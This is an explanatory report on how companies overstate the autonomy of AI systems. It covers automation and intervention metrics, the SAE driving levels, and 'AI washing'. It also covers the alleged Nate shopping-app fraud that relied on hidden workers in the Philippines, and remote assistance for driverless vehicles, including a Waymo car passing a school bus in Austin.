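# Overstating the autonomy of deployed AI: hidden human work, false claims, liability and verification

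## What counts as overstating an AI system's autonomy

An AI system's autonomy is the degree to which it completes its task without people, and a company overstates that autonomy when it leads people to think the system needs less human involvement than it does. For example, US prosecutors alleged in 2025 that hidden workers completed the purchases in a shopping app that the start-up Nate had presented as automated. A product name can also overstate autonomy, such as "Autopilot", the name Tesla gave to a system that drivers have to supervise. So can a report that an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step work on a computer, built something alone when a person kept correcting it. Customers rely on such statements when they decide how closely to watch a machine, and investors rely on them when they estimate how many people a business will have to pay as it grows.

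### Using AI, performing well, working without people

The claim that a product uses AI is separate from the claims that it performs well and that it works without people. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. An ordinary thermostat works without people and contains no AI. A transcription service can be very accurate because typists correct every file. A highly capable model has little autonomy if its developer sets it to stop and ask permission before each action.

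Capability means how well a system performs a task, whatever help it receives. Feng and colleagues (2025) argued that designers can set autonomy independently of capability, so a good benchmark score does not show how involved an agent's user must be. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, takes up this argument. Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

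*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of people and agents, includes a "rescue rate", which is the fraction of the agent's solo failures that the team completes once a person takes part. Suppose an agent finishes 60 tasks out of 100 alone, and a person's help saves 30 of the remaining 40. The rescue rate is 75%. If a company advertises "90% success", the figure is accurate for the team, but a buyer who takes it as the agent's own success rate, which is 60%, overestimates that rate by half.

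Among claims about AI, only those about working without people concern autonomy. "AI washing" is a wider category that includes any false or exaggerated claim about a product's or firm's use of AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) sorts the practice into types. A company that rebrands a rules-based workflow as "AI-powered" makes a fictitious AI claim, while one that doesn't disclose manual review of its outputs omits a limitation. Elsayed puts overstated autonomy and overstated capability under one heading, giving the example of a company that advertises a service as fully autonomous with "99% accuracy" although it has people in the loop. The two claims in that example need different evidence. Anyone with enough test cases can check the accuracy figure, which may well be true, quite possibly because of the people. Checking "fully autonomous" requires finding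 out who or what produced each answer.

### Where people stand in a system

People can have several roles in a system that its maker describes as automatic, and only some of those roles make a claim of "no human intervention" false. The claim is false if a person's action changed the outcome of the task or if the system had to wait for a person to act.

| Position | What the person does | Is "no human intervention" false? |
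|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Produces the result that the customer credits to software | Yes |
| Approving each step | Lets the system go on, or stops it | Yes |
| Handling exceptions | Takes over what the system cannot finish | Yes for those tasks, and so for any claim about all tasks |
| Helping from a distance | Advises or steers a vehicle or robot from elsewhere | Yes for every trip or job with help |
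| Checking results afterwards | Reviews finished work | Only if the check can change, hold back or undo the result |

A system that halts unless a person clicks "approve" still depends on people. Approval is the form of human involvement that companies are most likely to dispute, since a person who clicks a hundred times an hour may contribute very little thought. Lassiter and Bent count manual approval as an intervention, along with rollback (undoing what the system did) and other corrections. They also reproduce an OECD scale on which a "human-in-the-loop" system proceeds only if a person approves and a "human-on-the-loop" system acts unless a person stops it.

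When people handle only the exceptions, the accuracy of a claim depends largely on whether the company states the share of cases the system handles alone. "Handles 95% of cases without a person" can be accurate and useful, but it is false to say that the same service "works without human intervention". If a remote worker only advises a vehicle that still controls its own motion, it may be accurate to say that "the car drives itself" but not that there is "no human intervention".

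Human work done after the fact is the weakest evidence that a system's autonomy has been overstated. An auditor who samples last month's decisions has not intervened in any of them, and neither has a worker who labels old cases to train the next version. But an editor who corrects a document before the customer receives it has done part of the job.

A system may also depend on a person who watches, ready to act, but never has to. The phrase "no human intervention" leaves that person out. In *Alex Roy's Glossary of BS in Mobility, Self-Driving and Autonomy (Winter 2019/2020)*, the mobility writer Alex Roy complains about public demonstrations that produce headlines like "Self-Driving Truck Drives Cross Country" with no mention of the safety driver on board, and lists the companies behind them among the guilty parties. If that driver never touched the wheel, the trip involved no intervention,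 but it still needed a driver. A claim about autonomy therefore has to cover the supervision a system requires as well as the help it happened to get.

An assessment of autonomy also has to cover everyone involved. Feng and colleagues, in one of several frameworks for rating agents, grade them by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. That works when the user is the only person involved. But the customer of a service with a hidden workforce is also an observer, so a rating based only on the customer's role would give that service the highest level of autonomy.

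### Automation rate and intervention rate

A company can report these distinctions using two measures, which give different information. The automation rate is the share of tasks completed with no human action on the task. The intervention rate is the number of human interventions per task, mile or hour of operation.

If 100 tasks need 20 interventions and all 20 occur within 5 tasks, the other 95 tasks run untouched. The automation rate is then 95%, and the intervention rate is 20/100, or 0.2 per task. If the same 20 interventions are spread over 20 tasks, the intervention rate is still 0.2, but the automation rate falls to 80%. If all 20 occur in a single task, the automation rate rises to 99%.

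If A is the automation rate and I is the average number of interventions per task, then I is at least 1 − A, because every completed task that is not fully automatic contains at least one intervention. An automation rate of 95% therefore means at least 0.05 interventions per task, but it sets no upper limit, because the remaining 5% of tasks may need any amount of help. The automation rate alone shows what share of customers got a result from software without human help, but very little about how many staff the company needs.

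The definition of a "task" matters just as much. If a company processes 100 orders of ten steps each, and a person must do one step in every order, the automation rate is zero when counted by order and 90% when counted by step. Both figures are correct, but the company will prefer to advertise the higher one.

Researchers also disagree on how to calculate the intervention rate. Lassiter and Bent give one formula that averages over tasks and another that divides total interventions by total steps. *HAS-Bench* defines "human intervention rate" as the share of steps that people contributed. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people who work alongside web-browsing agents, measures how often users intervene separately from how much they do. It counts each unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention and measures intensity as the ratio of human steps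 to agent steps.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and a person takes over once and performs 10 of them. That is one intervention per task, or 0.02 per step. It is also a human share of 20%, or an intensity of 0.25. A company could truthfully report any of these four figures, but only the last two indicate how much of the work the person did.

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of an agent system called Zafin AIOS, classifies a workflow as not yet fully autonomous if it needs even one human intervention. Requests needed 2.9 interventions on average, with a median of 2. That median means at most half of the requests could have run without human intervention.

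The study also compares two codebases. Requests averaged 3 interventions on a pricing platform and 2.6 on a deal-negotiation platform. The pricing requests took an average of 6.7 cycles of work and the negotiation requests 9.4, so the rates per cycle were about 0.45 and 0.28. The same negotiation work therefore looks slightly more autonomous than the pricing work when interventions are counted per request, and far more autonomous when they are counted per cycle.

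### The driving levels

Road vehicles have the best-known scale of automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in 2014 and set out again in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its levels are Level 0 (no driving automation), Level 1 (driver assistance), Level 2 (partial), Level 3 (conditional), Level 4 (high) and Level 5 (full driving automation). *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains what each involves. At Level 0 the car offers warnings or momentary emergency help, at Level 1 it handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At all three levels the person drives and monitors the road. At Level 3 the system drives, but someone must be available to take over on request. At Level 4 it drives without needing a human driver within limited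 areas, and at Level 5 it does so on all roads and in all conditions. The most important boundary for claims about autonomy is between Level 2, where a driver must supervise at all times, and Level 3, where the system does all the driving while engaged. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, called this boundary "a very bright line" in an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). She said "There are no in-betweens!" in rejecting the industry's habit of advertising a "Level 2-Plus".

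A level describes the roles that the designers assigned, regardless of what people do in practice. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature. That person is still the driver and is neglecting the job. Similarly, a Level 2 car that covers a thousand miles without any correction is still a Level 2 car, because its design depends on someone being ready to intervene.

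Standard-setters have also tried to retire the misleading terms, though marketing departments have been slower to give them up. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international counterpart of the SAE document, lists both "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated. NHTSA avoids "self-driving" too, saying that people too often falsely associate the word with how they should use the cars they have now. In mid-2026 NHTSA still told buyers on its website that every vehicle on sale in the United States required the driver's full attention at all times.

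### "AI washing" and "autonowashing"

Both terms derive from "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. Gartner (2017), a technology research firm, used "AI washing" in a press release on 18 July 2017, although accounts of the term often credit the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, with defining it in 2019. At the time of the press release, more than 1,000 vendors were describing themselves as AI vendors or saying that their products used AI. Gartner complained that vendors were applying the word "AI" "a little too indiscriminately", not that people were posing as software.

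Axios, in *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019), applied the term both to products that run on simple statistics and to products that run on hidden human work. Frank Chen, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the outlet that investors had to distinguish real machine learning from marketing that disguises linear regressions or "a big team in the Philippines transcribing speech manually". These two cases differ in autonomy. A linear regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a line to data, runs without anyone present, so a company that sells it as AI may be stretching the word, but its customers still get an automatic product. A product that relies on manual transcription is not automatic, and its main cost is wages.

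Liza Dixon, a researcher in human-machine interaction, defines "autonowashing" as making "unverified or misleading claims" that misrepresent how closely people must supervise a partly autonomous product, service or technology (quoted in O'Toole, 2021, *Word*). The term started with cars. Dixon coined it in a reply to one of Roy's tweets, according to the Autonocast episode *Liza Dixon on Autonowashing and More*. Dixon's journal article *Autonowashing* (2020) then made the case for the term. By August 2021 it had spread far enough that O'Toole posted it, with Dixon's definition, to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

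This definition's strength is that it depends on how much supervision a system requires, so it covers the cross-country truck with the silent safety driver. Other parts of it are looser. Dixon also applies the term to exaggerated claims about what fully autonomous systems can do reliably under all conditions, so it covers capability as well as autonomy. Because the definition includes the word "unverified", a claim could count as autonowashing and still turn out to be true. Dixon also includes people who innocently repeat wrong information, yet calls the practice a form of disinformation, a word that usually implies intent. These problems don't matter much when deciding whether a statement is false, but intent matters a great deal when deciding whether someone committed fraud.

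Roy would go further than Dixon and treat autonomy as all or nothing, so that a vehicle requiring any human supervision would be called semi-automated, not autonomous or even "semi-autonomous". This rule suits cars well because drivers need to know whether they must watch the road, and it is dangerous to tell them they mostly don't need to. It suits services less well because it would give the same label to a help desk that settles 95% of its queries without staff and one that settles 5%, even though the difference matters.

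### Why outsiders find the claims hard to check

A customer who uploads a recording and gets back a transcript sees only the text, which is the same whether a model or a typist produced it. Speed and working hours offer hints, though a company can hire a night shift or describe a delay as processing time. A log of who or what acted on each task would settle the question, but the company keeps it. Elsayed describes this as an information asymmetry, common to AI washing and greenwashing, in which the firm knows the facts behind a technical claim and its customers and investors have trouble verifying them from outside.

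Testing a product more carefully is not a reliable way to detect hidden human work, because the hidden workers improve the outputs being tested. Axios reported that people often step in when algorithms fail at hard jobs such as transcribing audio or scanning documents. An outsider who submits difficult cases to expose the software's limits may therefore be sending more work to the staff.

An automation rate is also hard to call true or false without a date. It may describe last month's service, a demonstration on chosen cases, or the product that the founders expect to have in a year. Andrew Ng, founder of the AI company Landing.ai, told the outlet that many AI systems improve slowly and need a lot of human help at first. That is an ordinary way to build a product. Ng said the trouble comes when companies underestimate how hard the next step of automation will be or misrepresent the degree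 of automation "at a given moment".

Drivers are in a different position because they are the human in the system, so no worker is hidden from the customer. But they cannot see how the car would behave unattended in a situation it has not yet encountered, and many uneventful trips are weak evidence about that.

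## Human workers presented as software

The most direct way to overstate a system's autonomy is to have a person do the work and let the customer believe that software did it. Researchers who study how people use computers have used the same technique since at least the early 1980s. In what they call the Wizard-of-Oz method, a hidden person plays the part of a program that doesn't exist yet, or only half works, so that its designers can see how people would use it. The name comes from the wizard in L. Frank Baum's story, who works controls from behind a curtain.

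### The method in research

*The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) traces the technique of having a hidden person simulate a computer to a Johns Hopkins University laboratory in 1975, where it was called the "experimenter in the loop technique". J. F. Kelley, who wrote a thesis there, probably came up with the name "Wizard of Oz" at a seminar. Someone asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter, and Kelley answered that this was what happened to Dorothy.

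The early studies took care to make a person's work look like a computer's. Researchers at IBM wanted to test a typewriter that took dictation, which no computer of the time could do, so a skilled typist listened from another room and typed each word onto the participant's screen. In a study of a program for managing a checking account, participants read out set phrases to "train" a voice recogniser that was actually an experimenter with a keyboard.

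Kelley's own program, CAL, kept an appointment calendar and accepted requests in ordinary English. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) describes how Kelley gradually removed the hidden person from the system. At first CAL could not process language at all, and the experimenter simulated everything. Kelley used what people typed to write a first language processor, then tested it with 15 participants while the experimenter stepped in whenever it made a mistake. After each session Kelley added the new words and phrasings to the program. Once the program needed very few interventions, six more people used it without the experimenter's help.

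Kelley assessed CAL's performance only on those last six sessions, in which the software worked alone. The participants stored 87 appointments, and CAL got three wrong without anyone noticing, which gives a score of 97%. Kelley then added the errors that users caught, the attempts that CAL abandoned and the cases it settled by asking a question, which brought the total to 12 problems and the score down to 86%.

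Good and Whiteside, with their colleagues, used a hidden operator in the same way to develop an email program. They wanted the software to handle more and more input without the operator.

### From a study to a product on sale

A company runs a Wizard-of-Oz deployment when it keeps the hidden person in a product it sells. Kelley needed 21 people for the last two phases, for one session each, whereas a company wants as many users as it can get for as long as they will stay. Its customers pay for the result and rely on it, while Kelley's participants were trying out a program and lost little if it misfiled an appointment. Kelley used the illusion so that people would type as they would to a working program, and published what the experimenter had done. A company that hides its workers profits from the false belief itself, and loses that profit when it tells anyone about them.

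In a shopping app, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The customer taps "buy", and the app sends the company the product, the size, the delivery address and a means of payment.
2. The order joins a queue. Software may attempt it first and pass on its failures, or every order may go straight to people.
3. A worker takes the order, opens the retailer's website and fills in the checkout form as any shopper would.
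4. The worker marks the order as done, and the app shows the customer the same confirmation that an automatic purchase would have produced.

The customer sees only the first and last steps, so the company mainly has to keep the two middle steps from taking suspiciously long. Green and Wei-Haas had the same problem on a small scale when their students simulated a home-banking program. The illusion depended on quick responses, so the students stored common messages on single keys, and several groups found that two hidden operators worked better than one. A company can also identify its most important customers and serve them first.

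### Nate

Nate is the best-documented case of a company accused of presenting human workers as software. Albert Saniger founded it in 2018 to simplify online shopping. The idea was that a shopper who found sneakers on any retailer's site would tap once in Nate's app, and AI would choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to fraud, so most of the details below are allegations that no jury has yet considered.

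In its civil *Complaint* (2025) against Saniger, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges that the pitch deck for the first funding round described Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention" and called the app "the first non-human executive assistant". Saniger allegedly told one venture capital fund that neural networks processed the purchases and that an order took 10 seconds on average. The SEC alleges that the company actually had no working AI model for the app, and that contractors, mainly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand.

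An employee of another fund asked for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied on 28 February 2020 with a "success" rate of 93% to 97%, which excluded problems such as failed credit cards and out-of-stock goods and assumed a user base that fairly represented the entire world. For the company's target customers, Saniger put the rate above 99%. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time. Within five weeks, each of the two funds had invested $4 million.

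The investor had asked how often people got involved, and Saniger replied with a success rate, which a good call centre could achieve without automation. But his reply referred to "the automation piece only", so an investor would naturally have read the figure as a measure of autonomy. The figure may not have been accurate as a success rate either. In its summary of the civil case, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC alleges that Nate completed a smaller share of transactions than Saniger told investors.

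Nate opened its app to the public in July 2020 and went back to investors in early 2021. It said in its new pitch deck that its neural networks could "transact on websites in the same way consumers do". The round closed in June 2021. Investors bought about $34 million of shares, and Saniger sold one of them another $3 million of his own shares. On 11 June, an employee who worked on automation confirmed to Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

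Few people at Nate could have known this. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it, giving reasons such as that the data was a "trade secret". The SEC adds that he told the automation engineers not to report their progress to other staff. The dashboard matters to anyone who wants to check such claims, because it means that Nate had a measure of its autonomy and allegedly kept it from investors.

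Investors learned little from trying the product themselves. Saniger allegedly required engineers to stand by during demonstrations so that test purchases would go through. The engineers also had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. Gizmodo's *CEO Faces Fraud Charge After AI Shopping App Allegedly Found Using Humans* reprints an example from a 2022 investigation by The Information, a technology news site. When Paul Hudson of the investment firm Glade Brook ordered a pair of Levi's jeans, Saniger alerted colleagues in a dedicated Slack channel that a transaction needed processing right away. Hudson's order was therefore a poor sample of Nate's speed as well as its autonomy, since an ordinary customer's order would not have had the same priority.

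Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors, whom Nate called "purchasing assistants", worked from a call centre in the Philippines. In October 2021 a natural disaster there left Nate with a backlog of purchases, and Saniger had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania, according to a passage of the indictment quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025). At about the same time, as the holiday season approached, Saniger directed the engineers to build bots, which are scripts that can complete a checkout only on websites they have been prepared for. Saniger had previously assured investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots", which, according to the first pitch deck, "crash every time the merchant adds a new product".

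The bots made the claim about autonomy more accurate, since no person worked on the orders they completed, but the claim about AI was as false as before. The SEC accepts that from autumn 2021 the app completed a significant portion of transactions without manual processing, but says it used much less advanced technology than Saniger had advertised.

This also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting figures. Prosecutors put the automation rate at "effectively zero", while The Information reported that people handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during 2021, which implies an automation rate of up to 40%. Both can be right if the automated orders came late in the year, after the bots were introduced. The allegation of zero automation is strongest for the two periods when Saniger was raising money, and it would be wrong to apply it to the company's whole history.

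Even after The Information's article appeared in June 2022, Saniger allegedly claimed that Nate used people only for tasks such as labelling data and checking payment risk, and for completing purchases in certain "edge cases", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). Prosecutors say that investors had also heard about edge cases during their earlier checks. Investors told this would know that people were involved, but would still be misled if people completed nearly every purchase. Nate failed to complete its next funding round and ceased operations in January 2023. Investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

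On 9 April 2025 the SEC sued Saniger, and prosecutors announced one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Saniger raised more than $42 million according to the SEC, and more than $40 million according to prosecutors. The SEC wants the court to order Saniger to give up any gains, pay penalties and stay out of the management of public companies. Saniger, a citizen of both Spain and the United States, waived extradition, pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel said both cases were still in their early stages. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September 2026, and the court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026. The civil case had moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve Saniger with the papers in Spain.

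### Stores, legal letters and robots

Amazon's Just Walk Out system, which lets shoppers leave a store with their groceries without going through a checkout, is a less clear-cut case. Combs (2025), in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*, recalls a 2024 report by The Information that thousands of contract workers in India routinely had to step in to make the system work. Amazon disputed the press accounts of what these workers did.

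The number of workers cannot settle that dispute, because it does not show how many of them only labelled old footage for training. Estimating an automation rate requires the share of shopping trips in which a worker decided what was in the basket before the shopper got a bill. That share should matter a great deal to a retailer considering the system, because someone has to pay the reviewers, though it may not matter to shoppers, who could skip the queue as promised either way.

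Hidden or partly hidden human help is not rare. Gizmodo mentions EvenUp, a start-up that says it uses AI to automate writing legal claims but reportedly still had people correcting the AI's text in late 2024. PhilSTAR Life names Presto Automation, a drive-through ordering company that also relied on workers in the Philippines. A lawyer might well prefer a claim that a person has corrected. In Gizmodo's view, Nate got into trouble because it explicitly stated that people were almost never involved.

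A humanoid robot can have a hidden worker too. Under teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot's motion directly, perhaps with a headset and hand controllers, and the robot's arms copy the person's. If a company shows a robot folding shirts on a stage while an operator moves its arms, the audience gets good evidence about the robot's motors, hands and balance, but none about whether its software could fold a shirt. A video would look much the same if software were controlling the robot. People can more easily mistake teleoperation for autonomy when the robot has a body, because they see a machine doing the work and have no particular reason to wonder who is deciding what it does.

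A seller who discloses that a robot has a human operator is offering a different product from a seller of the same machine who doesn't. Buyers who know about the operator know that the robot may be unavailable when no operator is on shift, and can decide which rooms to let it into. Investors who know can count the operators' wages. But the disclosure needs to include a figure for how much of the work operators do, or buyers will learn no more from it than investors learned from Nate's mention of "edge cases".

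### What each task costs

Investors care about hidden workers mainly because of what happens to costs as a company grows. Nate told investors that the lack of human involvement would let the business scale, as Combs reports. A simple formula shows how much depends on this:

cost per task = software cost + (1 − automation rate) × labour cost

Suppose the software costs $0.10 per task and a worker costs $2.00 for each task done by hand. If the software completes 95% of tasks, the average task costs $0.10 + 0.05 × $2.00 = $0.20. If it completes none, the average task costs $2.10, more than ten times as much. That is also $0.10 more than an openly manual service would cost, because the company still pays for the software.

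If the company charges $0.50 per task, it makes $0.30 on each task at a rate of 95% and loses $1.60 at 0%. It breaks even at 80%, and below that each new customer adds to its losses. An investor who believes the rate is 95% will see rapid growth in orders as good news, but if the rate is actually 0%, that growth brings the company closer to running out of money.

The formula can understate costs at companies with high automation rates because it uses a single labour cost for every manual task, and the tasks that software cannot finish are often the hard ones. If each of the remaining 5% takes three times as long and costs $6.00, the average cost at a 95% rate doubles to $0.40. The company still makes a profit, but only a third as much per task as it had planned.

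### The bet that automation will catch up

A founder who knows all this may still choose to start with people. According to Combs, the indictment says that AI was "always the goal" at Nate, and prosecutors accept that Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. The plan in such cases is to win customers with manual work, learn from their orders, and replace the workers before the money runs out. That isn't dishonest if investors know about it. Green and Wei-Haas similarly argued for using people in small tests, where building special software often makes no sense while "flexible liveware" is available.

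Whether the bet pays off depends on whether the company automates before it grows. Suppose the company above, which charges $0.50 per task, handles a million tasks in its first year entirely by hand and loses $1.6 million. If it then reaches 95% automation and grows to ten million tasks a year, it earns $3 million a year and recovers the loss in a little over six months. But if it grows to ten million tasks first, it loses $16 million a year while its engineers are still working on the automation. Investors tend to reward growth, so a founder who has overstated the automation rate is under pressure to grow first.

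The bet also depends on the work becoming familiar, as it did for Kelley. The first participant to use the half-built CAL added 55 words to its dictionary, the second added 22, and after ten one-hour sessions new participants were adding very few. People do not have many ways to say that they want to move a meeting. Online shopping is harder to learn this way because retailers redesign their pages. The Information reported that Nate's software also had to find the right buttons without setting off trackers that look for bots. When a button moves, a bot prepared for the old page may fail where a worker can still find the button. Much of what Nate learned from its manual orders may therefore have gone out of date before its engineers could use it.

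Nate's goal was plausible. By the time prosecutors charged Saniger in 2025, Amazon, OpenAI and Google had all introduced agents that they marketed as able to shop for their users. But a founder can be right that a task will be automated and still be years too early, and a company that relies on human workers in the meantime has to keep paying them.

A sudden rise in demand quickly exposes the problem. Suppose each manual order takes five minutes, so a worker can complete 96 in an eight-hour shift. A company with 10,000 orders a day needs about 104 workers if it automates nothing and about 5 if it automates 95%. If orders triple before the holidays, the first company has to find and train more than 200 extra people, and the second about 10. Prosecutors describe Nate as being in roughly the first company's position in autumn 2021, when Saniger turned to the bots.

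Local disasters have the same effect, but by removing workers instead of adding orders. If a storm closes the only call centre for a day, the company with no automation has 10,000 customers waiting and the other has 500. Companies that rely on software have outages too, but they and their customers know which systems to back up. Nate's investors had no reason to ask how a storm in the Philippines might affect the company. Most of Nate's employees could not plan for one either, because, according to the SEC, they could not see how far the AI had progressed.

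### Who sees the customer's data

A worker who completes a task by hand has to see the information it involves. At an online checkout, that includes the purchase, the buyer's name and delivery address, and the payment details unless the company masks them. Many people who would let a program order a pregnancy test would rather not have a stranger do it. The SEC does not allege that Nate's contractors misused anyone's details, but customers can be wronged even without misuse, because they decided what to share believing that no person would read it.

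Kelley's study had a milder version of this problem. In interviews before the study, some people said they guarded their calendars closely. The participants then typed in their own appointments while the experimenter watched every keystroke on a second screen. They did not know about that screen, but Kelley had told them that the experimenter would be next door keeping an eye on the printout. They therefore knew that a person might read what they typed, unlike customers who are told that a purchase involves no people. They did not know that the same person might be answering them.

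Secrecy also hinders the usual privacy protections. A company cannot ask customers to let contractors read their orders without revealing that contractors do so. If it opens a second call centre in a hurry, as Nate allegedly did, customers' details may go to a new group of people in another country, and nobody outside the company knows to ask how it chose or trained these workers. A teleoperated robot in a home exposes customers even more, because the operator needs a live view of the room and can see anyone in it.

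## Remote human help for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles also get help from remote workers, though most of these workers cannot steer them. The most detailed public account comes from an investigation that Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, opened on 3 February 2026. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, sent Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), and the others sent letters. None of the seven stated how often its remote workers intervene.

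### From request to answer

In remote assistance, a person gives advice or approval from a distance while the vehicle still controls its own motion. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a car's driving software sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, and the request goes to an available agent with the right training. The agent reviews the scene, answers a question or suggests a path, and then returns to a pool of agents waiting for requests from other cars. According to Waymo's letter, the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers.

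The software can also reject or delay the advice. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up, the agent suggested that it rejoin the road, and it did.

A Motional car typically stops or slows to a crawl before it requests help. It sends a plan with the request, and a remote agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that take a car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

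The companies say that if the connection fails, the car pulls over or stops safely by itself. This is good evidence that the car doesn't need remote workers to stay safe, at least in the situations its designers planned for. It is much weaker evidence of autonomy, because stopping at the side of the road doesn't get the passenger to their destination. Waymo says that its cars sometimes request help as a precaution, even when they could confidently proceed. Other requests come from stuck cars that need help to continue the trip. Waymo did not tell Markey how many requests there were of each kind.

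### Teleoperation

Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to tell Markey that its remote workers may teleoperate a car, controlling its motion directly. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla describes this in its letter as a rare last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The workers can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, or change its route.

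Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote operations, including whether they counted as assistance or driving, and found that they followed the industry's best-practice guide for assistance. The audit supports Waymo's account of what kind of help its agents give, but Waymo did not mention any finding about how often they give it.

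### Delay and overseas staff

Senator Edward J. Markey also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker. The figures below come from the companies' letters and his office's 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Reported latency (milliseconds) | Location of remote workers |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No figure | Texas, Pennsylvania |
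| May Mobility | 100–140, worst case 500 | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | No figure | Texas, California |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | United States |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A car at 35 mph travels almost 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so a remote driver who sees the road that late could easily hit something. An adviser needs several seconds to read and answer a request, so the extra tenth of a second when the adviser is in the Philippines makes little difference. Latency matters most at Tesla, whose remote workers may drive the cars, but Tesla gave no figure for its latency.

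Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote workers overseas. Axios reported that its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed this at a Senate hearing on 4 February. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, although Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Agents in the United States handle collisions and other complex emergencies. Markey's objection about licences is stronger than the one about latency, because an agent may have to interpret an American road sign or signal. Other companies have advertised that they use remote workers based in the United States. In August, for example, Guthrie (2026) reported on a driverless-truck company's plans to do so in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*.

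### The school bus in Austin

The main evidence against the companies' assurances is now one wrong answer from a remote worker, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and the agent replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

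All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In Austin, the software correctly stopped the car, which broke the law only after a person answered its question. The software can probably reject dangerous advice most reliably when its own sensors can detect the danger, as with the cyclist. When it asks for help because it cannot tell what the sensors are showing, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

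Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or an agent without a US licence might explain the mistake. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the overseas workforce did not cause it. The NTSB has not determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The software had made similar mistakes before. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and a recall in December 2025. The events in Austin therefore don't show that the cars would be safer around school buses without remote workers.

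### Driving and advising

The companies say that the car does the driving and remote workers only advise. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo points out that its agents don't continuously monitor any car and that its software decides whether to use their suggestions. This fits the SAE levels, which depend on who does the driving, so remote advice does not stop a car from being Level 4. Markey replies that if remote workers help often, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention", even if nobody steers them remotely.

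Both positions can be correct, because a car can drive itself and still need human help. How much this matters depends on how often cars need that help. Markey's argument depends on the help being frequent, which his investigation could not establish.

Waymo withheld its rate, calling it a trade secret and saying that the raw number of requests was not material to understanding how its software performs, since the software resolves most requests on its own. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan, which would leave out the requests that the software resolved alone. Waymo withheld that figure too. May Mobility argued that companies measure remote help differently, so their figures aren't comparable and could mislead.

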